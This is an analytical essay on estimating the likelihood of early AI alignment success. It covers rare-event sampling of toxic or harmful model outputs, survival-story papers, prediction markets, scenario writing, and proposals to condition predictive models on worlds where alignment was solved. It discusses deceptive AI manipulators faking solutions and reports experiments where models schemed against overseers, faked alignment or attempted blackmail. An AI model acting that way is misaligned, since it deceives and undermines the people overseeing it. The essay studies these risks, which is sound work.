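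Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensembles on a larger model of the same family, with 33 million parameters. The rare event was a story that an automatic classifier rates as highly toxic. For one prompt, about a girl who finds an old cabinet, just over a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. They used 14,336 samples for each test of weighted ensembles and repeated each test 40 times. They grouped unfinished stories by the toxicity score so far, at random, or by the model's internal state first and the toxicity score later.

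| Grouping of unfinished stories | Tests that found no toxic story | Final samples that were toxic | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 6% | 97% | 0.38 |
| Internal state, then toxicity score | 3% | 77% | 2.16 |

A gain of 2.16 means direct sampling would need about twice as many samples for the same accuracy. The two lower figures mean the method did worse than direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity throughout produced the most toxic stories but still gave poor estimates, much like the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Early in a story, the score measures how toxic the text already is, which only weakly predicts how toxic it will become. The model's internal state apparently contains some information about how the story will continue.

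The gain of 2.16 is small and somewhat fragile. It comes from the best of several versions, and another version that also used the internal state first had a gain of only 1.01. Even for the best version, the estimates from separate tests had a spread of about one and a half times their average. Liu and colleagues report that this average was within about 4% of the direct estimate, but the direct estimate corresponds to only 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%.

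They also tried prompts meant to draw harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per test. For prompts about disinformation, where 2.6% of direct samples were harmful, the method's average was off by 14%. Two competing methods that learn a tilted distribution were off by 31% and 54%. Harmful answers this common hardly need special methods, though, because 1,024 direct samples would typically be off by about 19%. The advantage was clearer for prompts about illegal goods, where the probability of a harmful answer was 0.25% and one competitor found none.

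Weighted ensembles have a more dependable advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which made the event over six times as common, and reused their earlier samples. The two methods with a learned tilt gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original event. The best weighted ensembles stayed within about 2%. This would matter for alignment, where people are likely to revise what counts as a solution.

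### What a scenario forecaster could borrow

A forecaster could use splitting by writing scenarios in stages. She might write twenty short histories of AI up to the end of 2028 and sort them by how hard alignment looks and whether governments are negotiating a pause. She would then copy the histories closest to success, continue each copy separately to 2030, and repeat the process. At each stage she only has to judge what would happen next in a world she has already described, which is easier than imagining several surprising successes at once.

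The results of Liu and colleagues suggest two precautions. She should keep some of the unpromising histories, with larger weights, in case her sense of progress is wrong. In the early years, she should also group the histories by the kind of world they describe rather than by how much has gone well so far, because early progress may be a poor predictor of eventual success.

Importance sampling can help her divide her effort between pathways. With the illustrative numbers for early success, 300 scenarios drawn in proportion to their prior probabilities would include about 8 successes, including one or two with a long pause. If she instead writes 100 scenarios for each of the three pathways, she gets about 30 successes, including 10 with a long pause. Each scenario needs a weight equal to its pathway's prior probability divided by one third. Without the weights, the long pause seems to account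 for a third of all successes, when its share is 19%. People make this mistake when they brainstorm a similar number of stories for each pathway and then count them.

She could also start from one successful scenario, pick a random date in it and rewrite everything after that date. She keeps the new version if it still ends in success and otherwise returns to the old one. If she repeats this often enough, she will move away from the first success that came to mind and toward typical ones. This method can get stuck, as the language-model chains did. A scenario that begins with an easy problem will rarely turn into one with a long pause, so she should start from several different successes.

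These methods assume that each continuation is a fair draw from the model of the future. Writers tend to choose the continuation that makes the best story, and weighting can correct for this only if they know how strongly they favour such continuations. A forecaster could reduce the problem by listing several possible next events, giving each a probability, and picking one at random according to those probabilities.

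### The likeliest pathway in the model

The main limitation of all these methods is that they find the most likely pathway in the model, which may not be the most likely in the world. Dorman and colleagues found that many of the completions with the highest reading scores consisted of a few syllables repeated over and over, including a character whose name was a long string of "ru". No person would write such a story, but the language model gave it a fairly high probability. The sampler had correctly found how this model produces text that is hard to read, whereas a human author would more likely use long words and long sentences.

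Rare events make this worse, because they are the events we have the least data on to check a model against. The reading scores of the repetitive stories were well beyond almost anything in the model's training data, so its ordinary stories showed no sign of the repetition. A model of AI development may likewise fit the past ten years well and still be badly wrong about how an early success would happen.

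Importance sampling for a fair coin correctly gives 0.000039 as the probability of at least 70 heads. If the real coin has the 1% chance of bias considered earlier, the probability is about 0.0055, some 140 times higher. More runs would make the first answer more precise but no closer to the second, because the program doesn't include the possibility that the coin is biased.

A forecaster who draws histories by prompting a language model faces the same problem, because the language model replaces the coin. A partial check is to run the sampler on several models that make different assumptions about how hard alignment is, how governments behave and how large breakthroughs could be. If the dominant pathway changes from one model to another, the choice between those assumptions matters more than further sampling.

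## The pathways AI safety researchers give for a good outcome

A sampler or forecaster needs a list of pathways to start from, and several AI safety researchers have written one. They disagree about which pathway is most likely, partly because they define a good outcome differently. It could mean surviving for thousands of years, achieving much of the value the universe could hold, or solving alignment early, and the most likely pathway can differ for each.

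### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that the journal *Philosophy of AI* had already published with replies from critics, begin with an argument for pessimism. It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise was false. The three philosophers describe four ways this could happen:

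- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Survival here means that for a few thousand years humanity avoids extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world where AI systems govern but leave people free to run their own lives counts as survival. Only the alignment story resembles an early success, and it doesn't set a near date for that success.

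Each story has its own difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau by pointing to the money and talent going into AI and the possibility that human-level systems will design better successors. A ban would need the whole world to agree, even though every country could gain by cheating. Alignment is doubtful because people and AI systems may compete for resources, and because people plan to keep the systems under control. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect because small risks add up over thousands of years, but human overseers and shutdown switches sometimes fail.

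A risk of 0.1% a year leaves only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years, and a 50% chance requires a yearly risk below 0.023%. Treating the years as independent is too pessimistic, as it is in Harms's example of a hundred years with superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues reply that success wouldn't last, because as long as AI systems seemed safe, researchers would make them more powerful, and now and then a new capability would outpace the safety methods.

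The paper treats the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough for survival. The probability of doom is the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the layers before it failed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate this for several imaginary forecasters. The last column below shows the probability of each story given survival, in the order technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight.

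| Forecaster | Chance each story works if earlier ones fail | Doom | Share of survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 90%, 9%, 0.9%, 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 53%, 27%, 13%, 7% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 13%, 23%, 46%, 18% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 10%, 55%, 26%, 10% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% |

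The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly call this the ratio between the two probabilities of survival, which differ by less than a factor of three. From these figures they conclude that the probability of doom is at least about 5%. To get doom down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working.

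The moderate optimist gives every layer the same 50% chance of working, yet a technical plateau accounts for 53% of survivals and oversight for only 7%, because a layer gets credit only when the earlier ones have failed. This makes sense for the plateaus, since if nobody can build a powerful system, nobody finds out whether people could have aligned it. But alignment and oversight can both work at once, so the order between them is arbitrary. If they succeed or fail independently, and oversight gets the credit whenever both would have worked, the alignment fan's shares change from 46% for alignment and 18% for oversight to 28% for alignment and 37% for oversight. This makes oversight the dominant pathway without any change in the forecaster's beliefs.

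### Objections and replies

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. If a fifth story has a 20% chance of working once the other four have failed, the cultural plateau fan's probability of doom falls from 48% to 38%, and the fifth story accounts for 16% of survivals. Dung argues that adding a category for "anything else" doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. He treats the method's result as an upper limit on the probability of doom. Stories of destruction give a lower limit, since a list of them is also incomplete. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

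Dung's main example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and uncontrolled, where no single system can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such worlds as a special case of oversight, but in their replies they are happy to treat them as a fifth story. They also accept that their method gives an upper limit, though they doubt that it is far too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison makes their list seem more complete than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of surviving superintelligence.

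They also sketch a reason to prefer many superhuman systems to one. If each system has, for example, an even chance of being aligned, relying on a single system is an all-or-nothing gamble. In a large population, about half would be aligned, and the two halves might bargain and leave humanity with half the resources. They acknowledge that the systems might fight instead, or that the aligned ones might be weaker. Developers would also probably build the systems with similar methods, so the systems would tend to be aligned or misaligned together, making a large population almost as much of a gamble as a single system.

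Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper is too hard on the alignment story. Conflicting goals do not by themselves lead to destruction, as nation states show. Almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to seek power (instrumental convergence), but it does not follow that the system will want unlimited power. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but he does not always want more. The argument works only if destroying humanity for the sake of power is the best strategy for a wide range of goals, and the paper gives no reason to think it is. Svarc also criticises the paper's evidence, because half the examples in one list of alignment failures are older than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method they were supposed to discredit.

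Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with several of these points but say they only meant to show that alignment could well fail. They argue that states deter one another because they are comparably strong, whereas people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also cite newer experiments in which leading models schemed against their overseers, pretended to be aligned or attempted blackmail. This is a fair defence of a modest claim, but it doesn't help to rank the stories, because the other three also face serious difficulties and alignment's share of survivals depends on how it compares with them.

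Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a technical plateau would keep humanity safe, because fairly weak AI systems spread through banks, governments and armies could gradually make society fragile until a shock brought it down. Banks gradually became fragile before the financial crisis as they held less and less cash in reserve. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI systems could cause extinction, even over centuries, they would count as extremely powerful, so there would have been no plateau. This keeps the definitions consistent but makes a plateau harder to reach than the term suggests.

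The original paper describes an AI accident as one of the most plausible triggers for a ban, so preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. In its example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. In a reply, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could lead to a ban instead. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of such unrest permanently ending automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also do little to change policy in another.

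Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should give doom a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. A simple example shows how large such an effect can be. Four independent layers that each work half the time all fail in 6.25% of cases. Suppose instead that all four share one unknown chance of working, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each layer still works half the time, but all four fail in 20% of cases, because each failure makes it more likely that the remaining layers are weak too.

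*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes good outcomes by how much they improve the world. There are three: nobody builds AI that transforms the economy, somebody builds it but it never takes over, or it takes over but is aligned and accepts correction. Only the third leads to enormous abundance. If each of the model's four branching points is fifty-fifty, that outcome accounts for about 8% of the cases in which humanity avoids doom.

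### A market on why things turned out okay

Yudkowsky's list also has a demanding definition of success. He published it as a betting market that uses play money, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible future with advanced AI would have, and if people now alive do not die or suffer some other awful fate. When the market had 593 traders, these were the leading answers:

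| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| J. Something simple works, such as training AI on human writing and then rewarding kindness | 19% |
| I. AI advances slowly enough for safety work to keep up | 18% |
| Something not on the list | 16% |
| C. Aligning AI of the current kind is easier than Yudkowsky expects | 9% |
| M. AI systems solve alignment for us | 9% |
| B. Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort on alignment | 6% |
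| K. A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes the current kind | 6% |
| O. Early AI makes civilisation much saner and better coordinated | 5% |
| A. The world prevents AGI until people have enhanced themselves | 3% |

The four answers in which the problem turns out to be manageable without heroic effort (J, I, C and M) add up to 55%, compared with 9% for the two in which humanity deliberately holds AI back (A and B). The pattern was similar in the market's early days, when a commenter called Jennifer sorted the answers in an online discussion of the market, *Arguably the most important topic*. She found that those relying mostly on luck had 74% of the probability, excluding outcomes not on the list.

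The 20% threshold affects which answers can win. Yudkowsky called it "arbitrary and personal", and critics objected that a flourishing human civilisation across hundreds of galaxies could count as a failure. The threshold also nearly excludes a technical plateau, because people without powerful AI would probably never achieve 20% of what was possible with it. A similar answer, in which nothing much smarter than humanity is possible, traded at 1.2% when the Manifold question had 582 traders. One commenter thought the natural default was for AI to disappoint, and guessed that the answer traded so low because the market mostly attracts people with strong opinions about AI.

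Several answers can be true at once. If a model trained in the ordinary way turns out kind and then solves the remaining alignment problems, answers J, C and M all describe what happened. The market allows only one reason, so traders also have to guess which answer its creator would choose.

How finely the list divides the outcomes also matters. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. The average estimate was 58%, but when heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were listed separately, the estimates added up to 73%. Yudkowsky warns traders that listing fifteen stories about good outcomes could likewise make such outcomes seem too likely. In this market, however, the good outcomes must add up to 100%, so dividing them can only change how that total is shared among them. Several answers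 on the list describe the problem as easy, which gives that possibility an advantage. One trader took an equal share for every answer, about 6%, as the natural starting point.

Some of Manifold's prices are mostly noise. Answer E, that an AGI nobody could align happens to want a universe full of happy life, stood at 1.5% with 582 traders, 33% with 585, and 1.3% with 593. Answer K once jumped to 80%, which other traders blamed on one trader, Krantz, who had strong beliefs about it. On a version of the question where anyone could add answers, "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" stood at 14%.

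One trader pointed out that nobody can collect their winnings if they are dead, but this alone does not distort the comparison, since every answer pays only if things go well. The long wait is a bigger problem, because someone who corrects a bad price may have to hold the position for decades. One trader advised another to sell and bet on something that "resolves sooner". In the meantime, traders profit by guessing what others will pay. The results that hold across all three sets of prices deserve the most trust. Answer J stayed between 17% and 19%, and the two answers about holding AI back had a combined 7% to 10%. Answer I was less stable, ranging from 5% to 18%.

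### Miracles and muddling through

*Possible miracles* lists nineteen ways that things could still go well. Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen wrote it as an exercise for people who, like Wasil, found Yudkowsky's pessimism largely convincing. They wanted readers to work backwards from each miracle to a project that might make it more likely, and worried that the word "miracle" would suggest a chance below 1% and encourage people to wait and hope instead.

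Four of the nineteen pathways involve new ideas. The field then had fewer than 300 researchers, so a gifted newcomer might find an approach that everyone had missed, or better mentoring might help reasonably smart people find one. Six others would give researchers more time. Companies might agree to do less work on capabilities and more on safety, computing power might become scarce, or deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might never lead to AGI. People might also learn to copy human brains into computers and run copies of alignment researchers a thousand times faster.

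The other nine miracles are ways for alignment to be easier than expected. Training might not favour models that only pretend to be aligned. An AI system with roughly human values might want to find out what people really want, and so correct its remaining errors. Models might become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they would use more human concepts. There might also be a stage at which AI is strong enough to help with alignment research but still weak enough to align. Most of the nine depend on how hard alignment is, so their chances of happening are not independent.

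Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity could succeed without a miracle. He imagines a future in which the AI safety field stops growing, gains no influence and produces no surprising insights, and he still puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. When he wrote, developers trained models mostly to predict human text, with very little training by reward. He thought this improved the odds because the models would learn human concepts and have few opportunities to benefit from deceiving people.

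Simple precautions might then be enough for a good outcome. Developers could train AI watchdogs to argue that other systems are dangerous, search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, or train models on their own internal states. If this worked for systems of about human ability, aligned systems could outnumber misaligned ones and help keep those rare. Karnofsky expects the effort to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, but flawed precautions can still prevent harm.

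Karnofsky guessed that training would move in a less favourable direction, and it did, with the heavy reinforcement learning that made Leike nervous in 2025. The same shift has weakened Wasil and Larsen's hope that language models would keep imitating text without goals of their own.

Karnofsky's argument drew objections from both more pessimistic and more optimistic readers. One replied that the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media, have almost never foreseen their long-term effects. On this view, people have never really controlled technology, so a good outcome would need a radical change for the better, not merely the absence of a catastrophe. A more optimistic reader argued that language models learn human values easily from text, so developers could instil those values with carefully chosen data before a model was able to deceive anyone.

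Roger Dearnaley answered that knowing what makes people happy is different from caring about it. Models also learn competitiveness and ambition from human writing, and the history of autocrats shows how badly people can behave with unchecked power. The optimist pointed out that people who seek power may be unusually ruthless to begin with, which weakens the comparison with autocrats but doesn't affect Dearnaley's distinction between knowing and caring. We would expect a capable model to know what people value whether or not it was aligned, so this knowledge is very weak evidence that alignment is easy.

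### Writing forwards, backwards and with two endings

Lists of pathways include little about how one event would lead to the next, and researchers write scenarios to fill that gap. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He started with 2022, then wrote each later year as if the earlier ones had happened as he described. He told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he was looking for a plausible continuation of each year and was not confident in every detail.

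The result was unusually accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions, and the yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Some decline is expected because each year builds on a partly imaginary one before it. Even if all 35 predictions had been independent and 90% likely, the chance of getting every one right would have been only 2.5%.

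Writing a scenario forwards keeps each step plausible and leaves the ending open, but the most plausible next step is usually unsurprising. A history made up only of the most likely steps is itself very unlikely, just as a coin biased towards heads is very unlikely to land heads every time in a long run of flips. Real decades contain surprises, and a writer who always chooses the most likely continuation leaves them out and will rarely reach an early success that has a probability of only a few per cent.

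In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, ran a worldbuilding contest that fixed the ending in advance. By 2045, AGI would have existed for at least five years, there would have been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future would look bright. Entrants had to write a timeline from the present to that world and short stories set in it.

This approach conditions on success directly, so entrants spend no effort writing failures. But each entrant needs only one route to the ending, and the finished timeline doesn't show how improbable that route is. It is easy to accept an unlikely treaty in 2031 when the story depends on it. To find out how likely the route was, one would have to judge the probability of each event as if the ending were still unknown. The entries are also a poor sample of successes, since entrants who want to win have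 a reason to avoid the pathway they expect everyone else to choose.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and three others published in 2025, combines the two approaches. It runs forwards until the leading American AI company finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and the United States and China later make a deal. The team wrote the bad ending first, continuing the story in the way they thought most likely, and then added the other to show a more hopeful possibility.

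Because both endings share a past, readers can see which decisions separate them. This is similar to splitting, where a simulation continues several times from one promising history. But two endings side by side look equally likely unless the writers say how likely each one is, and here they wrote one because it seemed likely and the other because it was hopeful.

### Why detailed stories feel likely

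Adding details to a story can never make it more probable, because every world that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. If we add five details, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the longer story is about a third as probable as the original. Yet the added details may make the story seem more probable, which psychologists call the conjunction effect.

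In the best-known experiment, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When they had to choose which was more likely, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller."

Another of their experiments was closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group's typical estimate for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14%. The other group's typical estimate for both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break was 0.47%, over three times as high. The invasion provides a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine, even though it could also happen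 for many other reasons.

Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argue that people in the Linda experiment may not understand "probable" in the mathematical sense, and that they do better with counts. Tversky and Kahneman also found that counts help. They asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination. When asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the forecasters, who estimated probabilities for a living and saw only one version each. Readers of a scenario also rarely see the shorter version beside it.

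"Researchers solve alignment by 2032" is more probable than "an AI system shuts down a major port in 2028, governments agree to a pause, and researchers solve alignment by 2032". The longer version will often seem more convincing because it contains an explanation. People comparing pathways may therefore overrate a pause, which comes with accidents, summits and treaties, relative to alignment turning out to be easy, which involves few events to describe. Describing the pathways in equal detail helps, as does asking for counts, such as how many of 1,000 early successes involve a pause.

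Detail is still useful for finding out what a pathway requires. Kokotajlo reported that asking what would happen next made it painfully obvious how little he knew about the future. The phrase "governments cooperate" leaves out several steps, including who proposes the agreement, who inspects the computers and what happens when a country cheats. A forecaster can write the long version to discover these steps, then remove the details that don't matter before giving the pathway a probability.

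### Pathways that recur

The table shows which pathways appear in each source, with prices for those in the market. The two prices of about 1% are slightly older than the rest.

| Pathway | Cappelen and colleagues | Manifold | Wasil and Larsen | Karnofsky | *AI 2027*, hopeful ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known alignment methods are enough | Part of alignment | 28% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems help to align or control other AI systems | Part of oversight | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
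| People ban AI or deliberately slow it down | Yes | 9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technical barriers stop or delay powerful AI | Yes | About 1% | Yes | No | No |
| AI advances gradually without anyone slowing it | No | 18% | Yes | No | No |
| A new kind of AI is easier to align | No | 6% | Yes | No | No |
| Enhanced or copied human minds solve alignment | No | About 1% | Yes | No | No |
| Rival AI systems keep one another in check | Added in reply to Dung | 1.5% | No | No | No |
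| Newcomers to the field find a new approach | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it | No | 1.9% | No | No | No |
| An unaligned AI happens to want a good future | No | 1.3% | No | No | No |

Every column includes help from AI systems, whichever good outcome the source assumes. Technical barriers rate highly only where survival alone counts as a good outcome. Cappelen and colleagues make them one of four main stories, while Wasil and Larsen value them for the extra time they would give researchers. Under the market's definition of "okay", they have almost no value.

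Agreement among the five columns is weaker evidence than it appears because the sources' authors were part of one conversation. Wasil and Larsen were responding to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky was arguing against him, and Larsen later helped write *AI 2027*. People who read one another's work can easily overlook the same pathway. For example, only one column includes a breakthrough by a newcomer, although that is an obvious way for the single big jump to happen.

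## Asking a predictive model for a world where alignment was solved

Lists of pathways cover who might solve alignment and under what conditions, but not the solution itself. In 2022, a few AI safety researchers proposed getting the solution from a language model. They would give the model documents written as if they came from a world where people had solved alignment, then read the solution in the model's continuation.

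The proposal treats a language model as a predictive model, which predicts what people would observe given the observations in its prompt. To continue a document well, such a model has to infer what kind of world produced it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), which credits the strategy to a researcher known as Janus, gives the example of a prompt introducing the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A very capable model would account for how society had changed by then and for communications failing before the impact.

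Sampling from a predictive model is a form of conditioning, because the prompt restricts the model to worlds in which that prompt exists, and the model favours the more probable ones. This made predictive models look safer than AI systems that pursue goals. If a prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, the model should describe somebody buying them in a shop, since that is how people usually get them. A system built to maximise paperclips might do something far more drastic.

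### A textbook from the year 4000

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) gives a detailed example of such a prompt. In the history it describes, humanity bans research into more capable AI in 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spends 2% of its income on alignment. The ban holds for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work, and over the next century other people check it by machine and by hand. The prompt ends just before the text of the textbook, which the model then writes.

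A shorter prompt introduces an interview with Alice, the world's best alignment researcher. Jermyn saw that the same words could come from a real expert, an overconfident human or a deceptive AI playing along. To make overconfidence less likely, Jermyn added that Alice had solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers had confirmed the solutions. To expose a deceptive AI, Jermyn wrote a version in which a desperate country has promised control of its military to any superhuman AI that helps destroy its enemy. Only a misaligned Alice would have a reason to accept. But Jermyn conceded that a patient Alice could ignore the offer and steer humanity so gradually that people would think the choices were their own.

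*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a long research plan. It compares a model's training data to the output of a camera. A prompt can specify a world where the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not one where the diamond is really there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt can specify documents that report an early success, but not that the success is real. Specifying extra documents can make some kinds of false report less likely. If a textbook reporting the success stays online for several days, none of them April 1st, and well-known researchers endorse it with cryptographic signatures, it is probably not a joke. But a capable enough deceiver could arrange all of that too.

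### Who would have written the solution?

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that, as AI improves, impressive work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong game were most likely outstanding humans, but by 2022 a game that strong almost certainly came from a machine.

People are very unlikely to find a full solution to alignment within a year by ordinary research. A deceptive superintelligence is also unlikely to exist already in secret, but if one did, it could easily publish a convincing false solution. Given that a solution has appeared, the hidden AI can therefore be the more probable explanation, and the model would write whatever it expects such an AI to write. People who followed that solution might build an AI that served the deceiver, which could be fatal.

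A commenter on Jermyn's post raised this problem early, suggesting that the most likely world with a very strange history might be one where a deceptive AI had taken over. The AI would be putting everyone through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people elsewhere would simulate that world and copy its work. Jermyn asked why this would be more likely than people simply having done something odd. But in a follow-up that July, Jermyn similarly warned that asking for a perfect solution next year makes it far more likely that the answer comes from a deceptive AI.

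*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) suggests that an AI already in control of its own world might still produce fake research because it suspected it was in a simulation, or wanted influence in worlds where it did not exist. A thousand years of fake research would use very little of the resources of an AI that controlled galaxies. This matters even if no such AI exists, because the predictive model may still try to write what one would write. Nobody should take safety advice from a person's best attempt to do that, or from the attempt of a model with merely human ability.

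### How improbable a world can one safely ask for?

Lucassen and Hubinger turned the argument into a formula. They call a world natural if it contains no manipulative AI. Let n be the probability that the model gives to natural worlds before any condition, and let c be the probability that a natural world meets the condition. They assume that a manipulative AI always makes its world meet the condition. Natural worlds that meet it then have a total probability of n × c, and manipulated worlds have a total of 1 − n. By Bayes' rule:

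P(natural | condition met) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

| Chance that a natural world meets the condition, c | n = 0.9 | n = 0.99 | n = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |

When n is 0.99 and the condition has a one in ten chance of being true, the sampled world has a 91% chance of being free of manipulation. That falls to 50% if the condition has a one in a hundred chance, and to 9% if it has a one in a thousand chance. The chance is 50% when the condition is about as improbable as the manipulator. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a floor on how improbable the condition can be. If the condition is less probable than a malign superintelligence already existing, we should expect the model to write as that superintelligence.

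Early success had a probability of 2.7% in the illustrative table of three pathways. If c is 0.027 and n is 0.99, the chance of a natural world is 73%. But researchers in a natural world can still be wrong. If people also accept a false solution in 3% of the natural worlds without a true one, then 41% of the sampled solutions work, 44% are human mistakes and 15% come from a manipulator.

Lucassen and Hubinger also compare simulating a plan with carrying it out. They assume that the real world is natural and that any natural sample contains a working solution. If a real attempt succeeds with probability c, simulation is then the better option whenever n is greater than 1/(2 − c). This threshold is just over 50% for a plan that will almost certainly fail and about 91% for a plan with a 90% chance of working. With n at 0.99, simulation raises a 1% chance of success to about 50%.

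People can often try again after a failed plan, but Lucassen and Hubinger assume that reading one manipulated solution means losing everything, which makes the trade-off worse than it looks. They therefore suggest a lower limit on c, equal to the odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds of success by some other route. With n at 0.99, the odds of a manipulator are 1 to 99, so c should be at least 0.25% if the other route has a 20% chance of success, and at least 9% if it has a 90% chance. This means that people who are already likely to succeed should ask only for fairly ordinary worlds.

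Very improbable plans work better when each step is simulated separately. If a plan has two independent steps with a 1% chance each, a single simulation of both has only a 1% chance of being natural, while simulating them separately gives a 25% chance that both samples are natural. Separating the steps makes little difference for likelier plans. If the steps have chances of 90% and 10%, either approach gives about a 90% chance of a natural result.

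### Broad conditions and the guessing manipulator

Every detail in a prompt makes c smaller, just as it makes a story less probable. With n at 0.99, details that cut c from 3% to 1% lower the chance of a natural world from 75% to 50%. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore advise planners to think in specifics when estimating probabilities but to condition on the "broadest possible sufficient condition" for the outcome they want. By this standard, the textbook from the year 4000 is a poor prompt. Even if a ban on AI research had a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, it would have only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years, and no such ban began in 2000.

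Jermyn later argued in a comment that the formula depends heavily on the manipulator knowing what people will ask for. If it has to guess, and guesses right with probability p, the formula becomes:

P(natural | condition met) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)p)

People could make p small on purpose by thinking of ten conditions that would each work, such as ten weather patterns that would each shift politics in a helpful direction, and picking one at random. If each has a 1% chance of occurring naturally and n is 0.99, the chance of a natural world rises from 50% to 91%.

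Lucassen replied that randomising gains nothing over using a single broader condition. It only works if no two of the conditions can hold at once, since otherwise the manipulator would arrange for all of them. Suppose there are four such conditions, each with a one in eight chance in a natural world. A manipulator guesses the right one a quarter of the time, so meeting it doubles the odds of manipulation. But the condition "one of these four happens" has a 50% chance in a natural world, so meeting that also doubles the odds. Similarly, the ten weather patterns together have a 10% chance, which gives a 91% chance of manipulation without randomising. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before ruling out randomisation in more complicated cases.

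The reply does not refute Jermyn's wider point that a manipulator might fail. The manipulator's world would have to contain exactly the evidence that strangers in another world chose to ask for. The manipulator would also have to care about those strangers, and many misaligned AI systems might not. If one manipulator in ten cared, and half of those met the condition, p would be 5%. With n at 0.99 and c at 0.001, the chance of a natural world would then be 66% instead of 9%. A manipulator is probably more likely to lack the motive than to miss the right evidence, because "somebody publishes a solution to alignment" is the most obvious request that people could make.

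### Does a model infer causes this well?

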